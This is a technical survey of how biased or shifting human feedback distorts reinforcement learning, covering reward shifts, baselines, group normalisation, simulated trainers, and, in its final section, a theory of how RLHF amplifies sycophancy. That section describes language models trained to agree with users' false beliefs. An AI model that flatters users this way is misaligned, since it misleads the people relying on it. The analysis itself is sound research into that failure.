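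With 107 trainers, this version of the task worked about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and trainers who praised a lot were no longer less successful. Trainers successfully taught 19 far-sighted robots, which had a discount factor of 0.99, and 18 of them could reach the goal from all ten squares off the best path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only 2 of 26 did so with discount factors of 0.9 and 1, and none did with lower ones.

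Harsh trainers create the opposite problem. If the learner loses a point at every step, it gains by ending the episode as soon as possible. This is useful when only the goal ends the episode. But if a pit three steps away also ends it and the goal is seven steps away, a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 2.97 points by falling into the pit and 6.79 by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone added such a pit to their grid. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a robot that planned almost perfectly, trainers again did much better when the task continued after each arrival or fall (p < 0.0001, 31 trainers). When the episode ended instead, a robot that planned less well reached the goal more often than the near-perfect planner (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at maximising the flawed reward because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

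### Why a harmless constant can still slow learning

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy hard to find. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, tested this with a program that decides which jobs to accept from a queue. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for each action in each situation. Each version of the task added a different constant, from −8 to +8, to every reward. The ranking of policies was the same in every version, but the program's progress differed substantially.

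At a discount factor of 0.99, adding 8 points to each reward adds 800 to every value. The estimates usually start at zero, so the extra 800 has to be learned separately for each one. Small errors in learning it can hide the differences between actions, which determine the best choice. When Naik and colleagues subtracted a running average from the rewards, the program learned about equally fast in all versions of the task. On the original task, at a discount factor of 0.99, the largest values it learned also fell from about 268 to 0.4.

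Subtracting the average reward would be a mistake in a task that ends. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the goal. Subtracting the average, which is also −1, makes every reward zero, so the learner no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

Adding a constant to every reward also affects where a learner explores. In an endless task, a constant c is a special case of the safe bonus described above, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a bonus leads to the same updates as starting the learner's values at the potential. So at a discount factor of 0.99, adding one point to every step has the same effect as starting every value 100 points lower. Places the learner has already visited then have much higher values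 than places it has not, so it stays near where it started.

Knox and Stone saw something similar when they compared their robot, which updated the values of all 30 squares many times per step, with one that mostly updated squares near its current position. Larger tasks usually require the second approach. Both robots had a discount factor of 0.99 and went back to the start after each arrival. The first took 93 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and the second took 272. Knox and Stone think the second was slower because positive marks raised the values of nearby squares while distant ones stayed at zero. They did not test this by removing the positive bias, so something else may also have slowed the robot.

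### A shift shared by every action in a situation

A rater who has just watched an expert may mark down everything the learner does next. Suppose this subtracts or adds the same amount b whichever action the learner takes in a given situation. An algorithm that follows the *policy gradient* changes the policy by the mark times ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and ∇ stands for the direction of change in the policy's settings. The average effect of b on the update is

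Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

Action probabilities always add up to 1, so an algorithm cannot make all actions more likely at once, and an equal push on all of them cancels out. An amount like b is called a *baseline*.

The result also limits the damage from the out-of-date critic. Suppose the learner takes the good action, now worth 6, in 19 of 20 attempts, and a worse action, now worth 3, once. The critic still forecasts 10 for the situation, so the errors are −4 and −7. Each −4 pushes the probability of the good action down a little, and the single −7 pushes it up a lot, because making the worse action less likely makes the good one more likely. Over the 20 attempts, the net push on the good action is the same as with a correct forecast. The reversal described earlier happened because the critic's forecast was wrong for a square that only one of the actions led to,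 and that error does not cancel.

A constant added to every reward cancels out on average, but this can take many attempts. Suppose two equally likely actions earn 1 and 0 points, and the algorithm adjusts a score that controls how often it picks the better one. The adjustments are +0.5 and 0, with an average of +0.25. If the trainer adds 10 points to both rewards, the adjustments become +5.5 and −5. The average is still +0.25, but the learner now needs about 440 attempts, instead of one, before the typical error in its average is as small as the average itself.

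The shift is also harmless only if the learner treats each mark as a judgment of the action. A learner that adds up marks over time would seek out any square where the trainer marks generously, and might stay there.

### The same marks under COACH and TAMER

COACH treats the trainer's marks as judgements of this kind. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) if the marks equal the advantages or differ from them only by a baseline. Praise that fades as the learner improves therefore does not prevent COACH from converging.

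TAMER instead fits a model that predicts the trainer's mark for each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Because people react a fraction of a second late, TAMER spreads each mark over the learner's last few actions. If praise for a good action shrinks, the predicted mark for that action shrinks too, and TAMER may eventually pick a different action.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they put both objects in front of it, the robot correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was much weaker than the earlier burst,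 so it lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for driving forward. With COACH, any positive reward for staying would have made staying more likely.

In a wider comparison, one of the researchers taught the same robot five behaviours, including following the ball and going back and forth between the two objects. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. This is weak evidence about the methods in general, because the only trainer was a co-author who used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for.

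On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant of COACH that directly changes the score of the action just taken, so the cancellation shown above does not apply. If a trainer gave +1 for everything, the score of an action the robot takes 90% of the time would rise nine times as fast as the score of one it takes 10% of the time, so indiscriminate praise would entrench what the robot already does most often.

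In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH with three kinds of feedback: whether an action belongs to the right policy, ordinary rewards, and advantages. COACH could learn a suboptimal policy under all three, including advantages, which it was designed for. They proposed a version that updates by episode and proved that it converges for each kind of feedback.

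### Normalising scores within a group of answers

Developers of language models often remove shared shifts by comparing several answers to the same prompt. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has no critic and calculates each answer's advantage from the scores of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

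Scores of 2, 4 and 6 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If a rater halves these scores and adds 10, they become 11, 12 and 13, and the advantages stay the same. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number scales the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, and adding a constant moves the scores and the mean together. A rater who becomes stricter therefore doesn't change the advantages, provided that the new standards apply equally to the whole group.

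When answers are almost equally good, dividing by the standard deviation can give a bias too small to notice in the raw scores as much effect on the update as a large difference in quality. Suppose four answers all deserve a 5, but two of them get an extra 0.01 for a friendly opening. Their advantages become +1 and those of the plain answers −1, just as they would if the scores were ten points apart. *PearlVLA* (2026), which applies the same formula to a robot's plans, points out that if all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

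One distorted score can also shrink the differences between the other answers' advantages. For scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the advantages of the 4 and the 7 differ by 2.1. If the 8 becomes 100 by mistake, that difference shrinks to 0.08, and all four undistorted answers get negative advantages of about −0.5. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 2 for a group of five. The size of the distorted score is therefore hard to see after normalisation.

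### Warps that keep the order

A rater may stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without ever scoring a worse action above a better one. If the learner makes a single choice and the outcome of each action is certain, the best action stays the best. When scores add up over several steps, the distortion can change which choice is best. Suppose one route earns 3 points twice and another earns 5 and then 0. Without discounting, the first route has the higher total, 6 to 5, but if the rater squares every score, the second does, 25 to 18.

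Squaring a reward can also change which option is best when outcomes are random. A certain reward of 0.6 is better than an even gamble between 1 and 0.1, which averages 0.55. After squaring, the gamble is better, because it averages 0.505 and the certain reward is worth 0.36. Skalse and colleagues prove that little besides scaling the reward or adding a potential-based bonus preserves every such choice between gambles.

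*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a warp can harm learning even for single choices, where the best action stays the same. The learner has only a fixed set of n ratings. In the main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and raters report the square of the true reward on average, which lowers the scores of mediocre actions and leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged.

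Squaring shrinks the differences between rewards near zero. True rewards of 0 and 0.1 become 0 and 0.01, so telling them apart takes 100 times as many ratings if the random noise stays the same. Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the learner's loss of true reward shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings, even if the dataset covers every action equally. At that rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

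The worst case need not be typical, because at the top of the same scale, rewards of 0.9 and 1 become 0.81 and 1, which nearly doubles the gap and makes the two easier to tell apart. A rater who is lenient with anything decent would instead shrink the differences between good actions, and those differences matter most late in training.

Ji and colleagues also construct a case where some loss remains however many ratings there are, mainly because of noise. The dataset contains few ratings of some bad actions, and extreme ratings are more common than the algorithm allows for. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from actions with few ratings, but a rating that is high by chance can outweigh the penalty. If the algorithm knows how the noise is distributed, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of ratings grows, although the warp can still slow the decline.

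Asking people to compare actions avoids the slowdown if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. But the advantage disappeared when Ji and colleagues applied the same warp to comparisons. With two actions and moderate noise, a learner needed fewer ratings than comparisons. Whether comparisons are better therefore depends on whether people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. The Chatbot Arena votes and the driving experiment suggest that the answer differs by the kind of bias.

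### Bonuses tied to a feature

Ji and colleagues analyse only distortions that preserve the order of rewards, because they think a rater's bias should not hide the best action. They acknowledge that bias can hide it in an earlier model, where raters add a different amount to each action's reward. That model better describes raters who favour long or confident answers, such as those who gave the confident-looking action B an extra 0.3.

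When rewards add up over time, even a small bonus can change what is learned. A trainer might give an extra 0.1 points for each confident-looking movement and 5 points for reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that keeps moving confidently forever collects a discounted total of 10 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

Subtracting a baseline or normalising within a group does not remove this kind of bias, because the bonus differs between actions in the same situation. Training against a reward model can increase the bias.

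| Distortion | Effect on the best policy | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling, fixed throughout | None | Weaker or stronger updates; a learner that keeps some randomness picks the best action less or more often |
| Scaling that changes during training | None, if all marks change together | An out-of-date critic can favour a worse action for a time |
| Constant on every step, in episodes of fixed length or endless tasks | None | Can slow value estimates and discourage exploration |
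| Constant on every step, where the learner can end the episode | Praise can make circling best; punishment can make quick failure best | Better planning can make the result worse |
| Shift shared by all actions in a situation, with marks used as advantages | None | No change to the average policy gradient, but individual updates vary more |
| Shift shared by all actions in a situation, with marks added up as reward | Can change | Draws the learner to situations with generous marks |
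| Order-preserving warp, single choice with certain outcomes | None | Differences shrink where the scale is flat, so the learner needs more ratings |
| Order-preserving warp, several steps or uncertain outcomes | Can change | More data can make the learner surer of the wrong policy |
| Bonus for a feature | Can reverse the order of actions | More data makes the learner surer of the wrong action |

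## Simulated trainers: how much performance is lost

Theory shows which distortions can mislead a learner, but not how much they reduce performance on a particular task. To measure this with simulated trainers, researchers train one learner on the true reward and others on distorted versions, then compare them all on the true reward.

### A trainer who gets stricter after every good game

After their rating trials, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer whose standards rise as the learner improves. The learner used Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a common algorithm with a critic. It played four Atari games for 10 million steps each. The simulated trainer multiplied the points from the game by a factor between 0 and 1:

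mark = factor × points from the game

The factor starts at 1 and falls as the learner's best score rises. Suppose it falls in a straight line, from 1 at a best score of 0 to 0 at a best score of 100. Once the learner has had a game of 20 points, hitting a brick worth 1 point earns it only 0.8. If the factor instead halves with every 10 points, the same brick earns 0.25. (These slopes are invented, as the paper does not give the real ones.)

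The fall was either linear or exponential. The trainer updated the factor at every new record, every 2 million steps, or once, halfway through training. The table gives the average true score over the last million steps.

| When and how the factor falls | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no distortion) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
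| Once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every record, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every record, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The paper's summary reports a loss of up to 98%, which matches Breakout's fall from 24.2 to 0.4. Pong scores can be negative, so a percentage loss makes more sense when measured from the worst possible score, which is −21 because a game ends when one side has 21 points. Measured that way, Pong's fall from 15.4 to −20.3 is also 98%.

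In Ramesh and colleagues' table, a single exponential change reduced the score to 0.4 in Breakout, and lowered it by 75% in Beam Rider and 31% in Space Invaders. For the exponential fall, these results contradict their conclusion that a trainer who changes rarely does little damage. With a single linear change, the learner scored higher than with the true reward in all four games, and twice as high in Beam Rider.

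They also conclude that more frequent changes do more harm. With the linear fall, every game ended with a lower score when the factor changed at every record than when it changed once. With the exponential fall, however, Beam Rider's score was higher when the factor changed at every record (239.7) than when it changed once (121.9).

Their last conclusion, that the exponential fall is worse than the linear one, holds in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions are Pong and Space Invaders with a change at every record, where the linear fall was much worse. One possible reason is that a linear fall can reach zero, leaving the learner with no reward, while an exponential fall only approaches it. Without the slopes, one can't tell whether the shape of the fall matters or only its size.

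The paper does not report how many times each condition was run, and the table has no error ranges. Two runs of the same algorithm can get quite different scores because of random variation, so the difference between 15.4 and 16.0 in Pong is weak evidence of a real effect. The evidence that the exponential fall does harm is stronger, since all twelve results are below the undistorted score for the same game.

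Scaling alone leaves the best policy unchanged, so most of the loss probably comes from the learning process. In Breakout, the learner ended near zero even though it had another 5 million steps to adjust after the single change. An out-of-date critic could explain a temporary drop, but probably not this lasting one. The marks may have become too small to learn from. A2C also usually includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and this bonus does not shrink when the marks do. Ramesh and colleagues did not test these explanations.

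Pong may differ because losing a point gives a negative reward. The formula would shrink these penalties along with the rewards, but in the paper's description, the trainer punishes more as the learner improves. If the simulation followed the description, it also changed how much losing a point mattered relative to winning one, which could change the best policy.

The simulated trainer was probably much harsher than the people in the rating trials. After watching an expert, people rated a middling player roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points lower out of 5, a reduction of about a tenth to a third, depending on the game and on whether the lowest mark, 1, counts as no reward. People also became more generous after watching a beginner, so a human trainer should become less harsh when the learner gets worse. The simulated trainer never did, because it compared the learner with its best game ever. The 98%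 figure therefore shows what can happen when a trainer permanently withdraws most of the reward, and is not a good estimate of the performance lost to ordinary contrast effects. No one seems to have repeated the simulation in 2025 or 2026 with a factor fitted to people's ratings.

### Harsh and generous marks that stay the same

A trainer can also be equally harsh from start to finish. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, studied this with programs that translated TED talks into English from German and Chinese. The programs first learned from about 190,000 example translations. They then translated roughly 165,000 more sentences and received one rating for each. The true reward was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The simulated rater raised this score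 to a power:

rating = (true score)^ρ

The rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and generous when ρ is below 1. A translation with a true score of 0.3 gets a rating of 0.008 at ρ = 4 and 0.74 at ρ = 0.25. Better translations always get higher ratings, so this is an order-preserving warp.

When the ratings equalled the true scores, training raised the average score by 2.82 points (from 38.26 out of 100) for German and by 1.08 points (from 32.79) for Chinese. The researchers tried six distorted raters, with ρ from 0.25 to 4, and repeated each experiment five times. With most of the distorted raters, training kept at least 90% of the improvement. Generous ratings reduced the improvement by at most 7% for German and did not reduce it for Chinese. Only the harshest rater caused a large loss, which reached 35% of the improvement for Chinese.

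The shape of the curve helps explain why harshness did more harm. Most translations had low scores, where the harsh curve is nearly flat. Translations that score 0.3 and 0.4 get harsh ratings only 0.018 apart, but generous ratings 0.055 apart. The generous rater therefore gives the learner a clearer signal about which translation is better.

The 35% is a share of the improvement, whereas the losses in the Atari table are shares of the whole score. With the harshest rater, the Chinese program finished at about 33.5 points instead of 33.9, a loss of about 1% of its total score. The program was already competent when it started, so much less of its score depended on the feedback than for an Atari player that started from nothing.

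The program's use of its critic probably helped too. The critic had learned from undistorted scores, so its forecasts were far too high when the harsh ratings began. But the algorithm only subtracted the forecast from the final rating, as a baseline, so errors in the forecast cancelled out on average. A2C for Atari games normally also adds the critic's forecast of later rewards, and errors in that forecast need not cancel.

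Nguyen and colleagues also added random noise, fitted to how much real people's ratings of the same translation varied. Noise at the human level reduced the improvement by about 30%, nearly as much as the harshest rater did, while noise with a fifth of that variance caused no loss. The program received only one rating per sentence, so it could do little to average out the noise. More ratings would reduce this loss and help a learner detect the small differences between a harsh rater's scores. They would not correct for a rater who favoured a particular style of translation, a bias this simulation did not include.

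### Wrong, short-sighted and withheld answers

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues tests the effects of errors in comparisons instead of ratings. Its simulated teachers choose between two clips of a robot, and their choices train a reward model. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Each faulty teacher had only one fault, to isolate its effect.

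Wrong answers did the most obvious damage. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the teacher that gave wrong answers at random 10% of the time, and with another that followed the Bradley–Terry model and so made most of its mistakes on close pairs. The scores appear only in charts. The discussion does not list the "myopic" teacher, which weights the end of a clip most heavily, among the harmful ones. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight in this teacher's judgement. A walking robot repeats the same movement, so those steps may represent the whole clip quite well. The bias could matter much more in a task where an early mistake has consequences later.

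Another teacher skips a comparison when both clips earn less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length. If the policy earns 800 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 40 in a 50-step clip, so the teacher skips any pair in which both clips earn less than 4. The teacher's standard rises with the learner's performance, as in the Atari simulation, but the answers it gives are correct. On the four-legged walking task, this teacher was more useful than one that answered every question perfectly. A teacher that declared a tie when the clips were about equally good was also more useful than the perfect one. A rising standard is therefore not harmful in itself, and its effect depends on how it changes the feedback.

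More recent simulations show a similar difference between small and large amounts of error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the simulated rater grades whole episodes on a four- or six-level scale, and random grades replace some of the correct ones. The policy improved more slowly as the number of random grades increased.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, trained simulated robots to develop a range of useful behaviours, such as running and backflips. A simulated rater labelled 1,400 short clips by type of behaviour, or as irrelevant. The researchers then tested the robots on twelve tasks. With 10% wrong labels the robots did somewhat worse, and with more than 50% they did much worse when using their skills without further training. Extra training on the true reward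 improved the skills in every condition, so good feedback later could repair at least part of the damage.

Two other raters in this study weighted the parts of a clip unequally. The "amnesic" rater gave more weight to the end, like Lee and colleagues' myopic teacher, while this study's "myopic" rater gave more weight to the beginning. Both lowered performance by similar amounts. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest that the 25-step clips were too short for the difference to matter.

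The kind of mistake an adviser makes can matter as much as how often it makes one. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) varied how often an adviser was available and how often its advice was correct. Their learner had to find a goal on a grid, and the goal moved every ten episodes. When the adviser was wrong, it always recommended the worst possible move, and the learner always followed any advice it got.

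| Adviser available | Advice correct | Average reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 20% of the time | 20% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Always | 100% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz conclude from 1,250 runs that advice has to be available and correct at least 60% of the time. They tested only in steps of 20 percentage points, so the true limits could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The limits would probably be lower if wrong advice were a random move instead of the worst one. The learner also followed the bad advice during the test, so part of the loss comes from following it rather than from learning the wrong thing. That part of the loss wouldn't occur if a person only rated what the learner had already done.

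### A standard that helps the learner

Judging a reward against a standard can also improve learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, wanted to know why people compare what they have with what they expected or hoped for. They gave simulated learners a reward with up to three parts, each with its own weight:

- the true reward
- the true reward minus what the learner expected from that action
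- the true reward minus a fixed standard

In the simplest task, the learner searches a grid of 49 squares for food and gets 1 point for each step it spends at the food. With a standard of 0.9, each step on an empty square counts as −0.9 before weighting. Visited squares soon look worse than unvisited ones, so the learner keeps exploring until it finds the food. A learner with only the true reward gets 0 on every empty square and wanders at random.

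The table compares learners given only the true reward with learners given only the difference from a fixed standard. The last three tasks involve repeated choices among ten options with random payoffs.

| Task | Total true reward, trained on true reward | Total true reward, trained on difference from standard |
|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 2,097 |
| Learner moves to a random square after finding food | 383 | 772 |
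| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 |
| Ten options of varied quality | 4,384 | 4,649 |
| Ten nearly equal options | 4,792 | 4,786 |
| Ten options that keep changing | 32,220 | 30,880 |

The standard helped most when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary learner that keeps finding food on a square eventually gives that square a value of 100, and it takes a long time to unlearn this value after the food has gone. With a standard of 0.95, the value only reaches 5, so the learner abandons the square sooner. Subtracting the learner's expectations as well raised the total for this task from 2,669 to 2,846.

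A badly chosen standard harmed the learner's performance. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, the learner sometimes took long detours around the food. In a simplified version, finding the food sent the learner back to the start, and it had learned to value the starting squares so little that it avoided the food. Lowering the standard by 10% halfway through the learner's life raised its average total from 132 to 145. With the ten options that kept changing, the learner did best when the standard rose throughout. Its total then reached 34,609, although individual results varied by about 10,000.

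This result seems to contradict the Atari simulation because the two trainers change the reward in different ways. Dubey and colleagues subtract a standard from the reward, so a poor result becomes a punishment and pushes the learner to try something else. Ramesh and colleagues multiply the reward, so a reward of zero stays zero and good results become harder to notice. The food tasks also never end, so with a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.9 from every reward has the same effect as starting all the values 90 points too high. In a task that the learner can end, the same subtraction could make quick failure the best choice.

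People's judgements may be closer to subtraction than to multiplication. On average, workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study praised a virtual dog for a step after bad behaviour and punished it for the same step after mediocre behaviour. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot turn praise into punishment. The Atari rating trials do not settle the question, because they varied the middling player's level only in Pong, and Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether ratings shifted by a fixed amount or in proportion to the quality of play.

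Even so, a human trainer's rising standards may not help. Dubey and colleagues searched through many standards and weights and reported the best for each task, whereas a human trainer's standard depends on what they have seen and what they expect, and may not suit the learner.

### How simulated trainers differ from people

A simulated trainer with no deliberate errors can still be worse than a person. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, compared the two using Policy Shaping, a method that treats feedback as evidence about whether an action was right. Griffith and colleagues had introduced it in 2013 and tested it only with a simulated teacher. The method assumes that each piece of feedback is correct with probability C. If an action has received d more positive marks than negative ones, then

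probability that the action is good = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The learner multiplies this by the probability it would otherwise give the action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With C at 0.7, one positive mark gives a probability of 70% and three give 93%. At 0.5, the learner ignores the feedback. The method handles random errors well, because repeated marks tend to correct them. But if a teacher always criticises a good action, with C at 0.7, three marks lower its probability to 7% and ten lower it to 0.02%. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again.

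In the experiment, 26 volunteers and a simulated teacher judged the same recorded moves in two small versions of Pac-Man. The simulated teacher was based on one strategy that always won. It praised moves that matched this strategy and criticised others, even those from another winning strategy. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
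| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Human, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Human, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Without special instructions, the volunteers improved the score two to three times as much as the simulated teacher. The researchers think this was because people accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher was systematically biased towards its own. The volunteers' advantage almost disappeared when they were told that silence would count as approval, so the value of human feedback also depends on what people think their feedback means.

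Hussonnois and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they labelled clips themselves in a simpler navigation task. Their labels disagreed with the simulated rater's 30% of the time, partly because the simulated rater rejected any path that ended just outside the target area, while people often accepted it. The learned behaviours still looked much alike with both kinds of labels. The test used 400 labels from researchers who knew the task well, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary raters would do.

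Replacing fixed rules with an AI model that imitates people would not necessarily make a simulation more realistic. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared AI agents with the human participants in published studies. In half of the cases where people had shown an effect in one direction, the agents showed no effect or the opposite effect. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice as large as the published ones, and they were more often too large than too small. These agents did not train a learner, but a simulated rater with the same weaknesses could have the wrong bias or a greatly exaggerated one.

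None of these simulated trainers changes its method when training goes wrong. People sometimes do, as many of Knox and Stone's trainers did when their robots kept going in circles. The simulated Atari trainer kept its factor low even when the learner was scoring almost nothing at Breakout. A person would probably notice and start praising small successes again. That could reduce the performance loss, or it could give the learner another standard to adjust to.

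## Theory: how training against a reward model enlarges a rater's preference

Many of the simulated trainers scored the learner directly. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to people's comparisons scores the learner instead, and training against it can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the learner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how this happens when a user states a false belief and a language model can either agree with it or correct it. Calculations without a named source again use invented numbers.

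### From votes to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the gap between the two answers' scores. Fitting a reward model works backwards from the votes to the gap:

score gap = ln(share of votes for A / share of votes for B)

If raters choose agreeing answers over correcting ones 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points, in favour of agreement.

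Covering both sides of every debate would not remove the preference, because a rater with this bias prefers a defence of a claim when the user believes it and a rebuttal when the user doubts it. Discarding raters who disagree with the rest does not help either if most raters share the bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out for biases that come from shared working conditions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question.

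### From scores to behaviour

Training against a reward model usually raises the average score while a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting one:

objective = average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy moves further towards high-scoring answers. The policy that maximises this objective reweights the starting one exponentially:

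new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by a single factor:

new odds = starting odds × e^(β × score gap)

When raters prefer agreement by only 60 to 40, the reward gap is ln 1.5, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, or about 7.6 at a pressure of β = 5. For a model that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, this raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.90, so the trained model agrees 65.5% of the time.

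| Optimisation pressure | Factor on the odds | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 36% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65.5% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 58 | 94% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 99.9% | 77% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained language models at settings equivalent to pressures of 1, 2 and 10, so the middle of the table is realistic. The paper also derives the same multiplication of odds and shows that, at a pressure of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if it was equally likely to give either answer at the start. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51–49.

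This happens even if the reward model represents the votes perfectly, so a more accurate one would not prevent it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, would not prevent it either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that, under its assumptions, DPO has the same best policy as training against a reward model.

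The same multiplication applies to other preferences that raters share. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that raters favour familiar text and argues that this is a major reason why trained models give less varied answers.

### Which habits grow

In practice, agreeing answers do not all get the same score. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general rule, the covariance theorem, which holds for any trait of an answer. Give each answer a weight of e^(β × score). Then

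change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights than answers without it. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the rule becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / average weight

where p is the trait's starting frequency, and W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the 60–40 example at a pressure of 5, W₁ is 7.59 if W₀ is 1, and the average weight is 0.2 × 7.59 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.32. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59 / 2.32 = 0.455, which again takes agreement from 20% to 65.5%.

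The factor p × (1 − p) is zero for a policy that never or always shows the trait. Reweighting only makes existing answers more or less likely, so it cannot strengthen a trait that never occurs. If the trait always occurs, there are no answers without it to take probability from. When p is close to 0 or 1, the change is usually small. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in the correct answer, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

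This protection weakens as the pressure rises. In the last column of the table, a model that starts out agreeing in one of every 1,000 answers still agrees less than 1% of the time at a pressure of 5, but 77% of the time at a pressure of 20. A real training run might never reach that rate, because it has to sample the rare answers before it can reinforce them.

Training can also make a trait more common without raters wanting it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a model whose confident-sounding answers are more often correct. Suppose half the answers sound confident, and 70% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the hesitant ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, training raises the share of confident answers to at most 58%, their share among the correct answers. But if the fitted reward model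 rewards confidence itself, the share can rise further.

Strong pressure can even reverse the direction of a change, because exponential weights give rare, very high scores a large influence. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. In a similar example, half of a model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and these score 0 except for one in 100, which scores 5. Correcting answers therefore average 1, and agreeing answers average 0.05. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement falls from 50% to 40%, but at a pressure of 2 it rises to 97%, almost all of it from the rare high-scoring answers. The gap in average scores therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when the pressure is weak.

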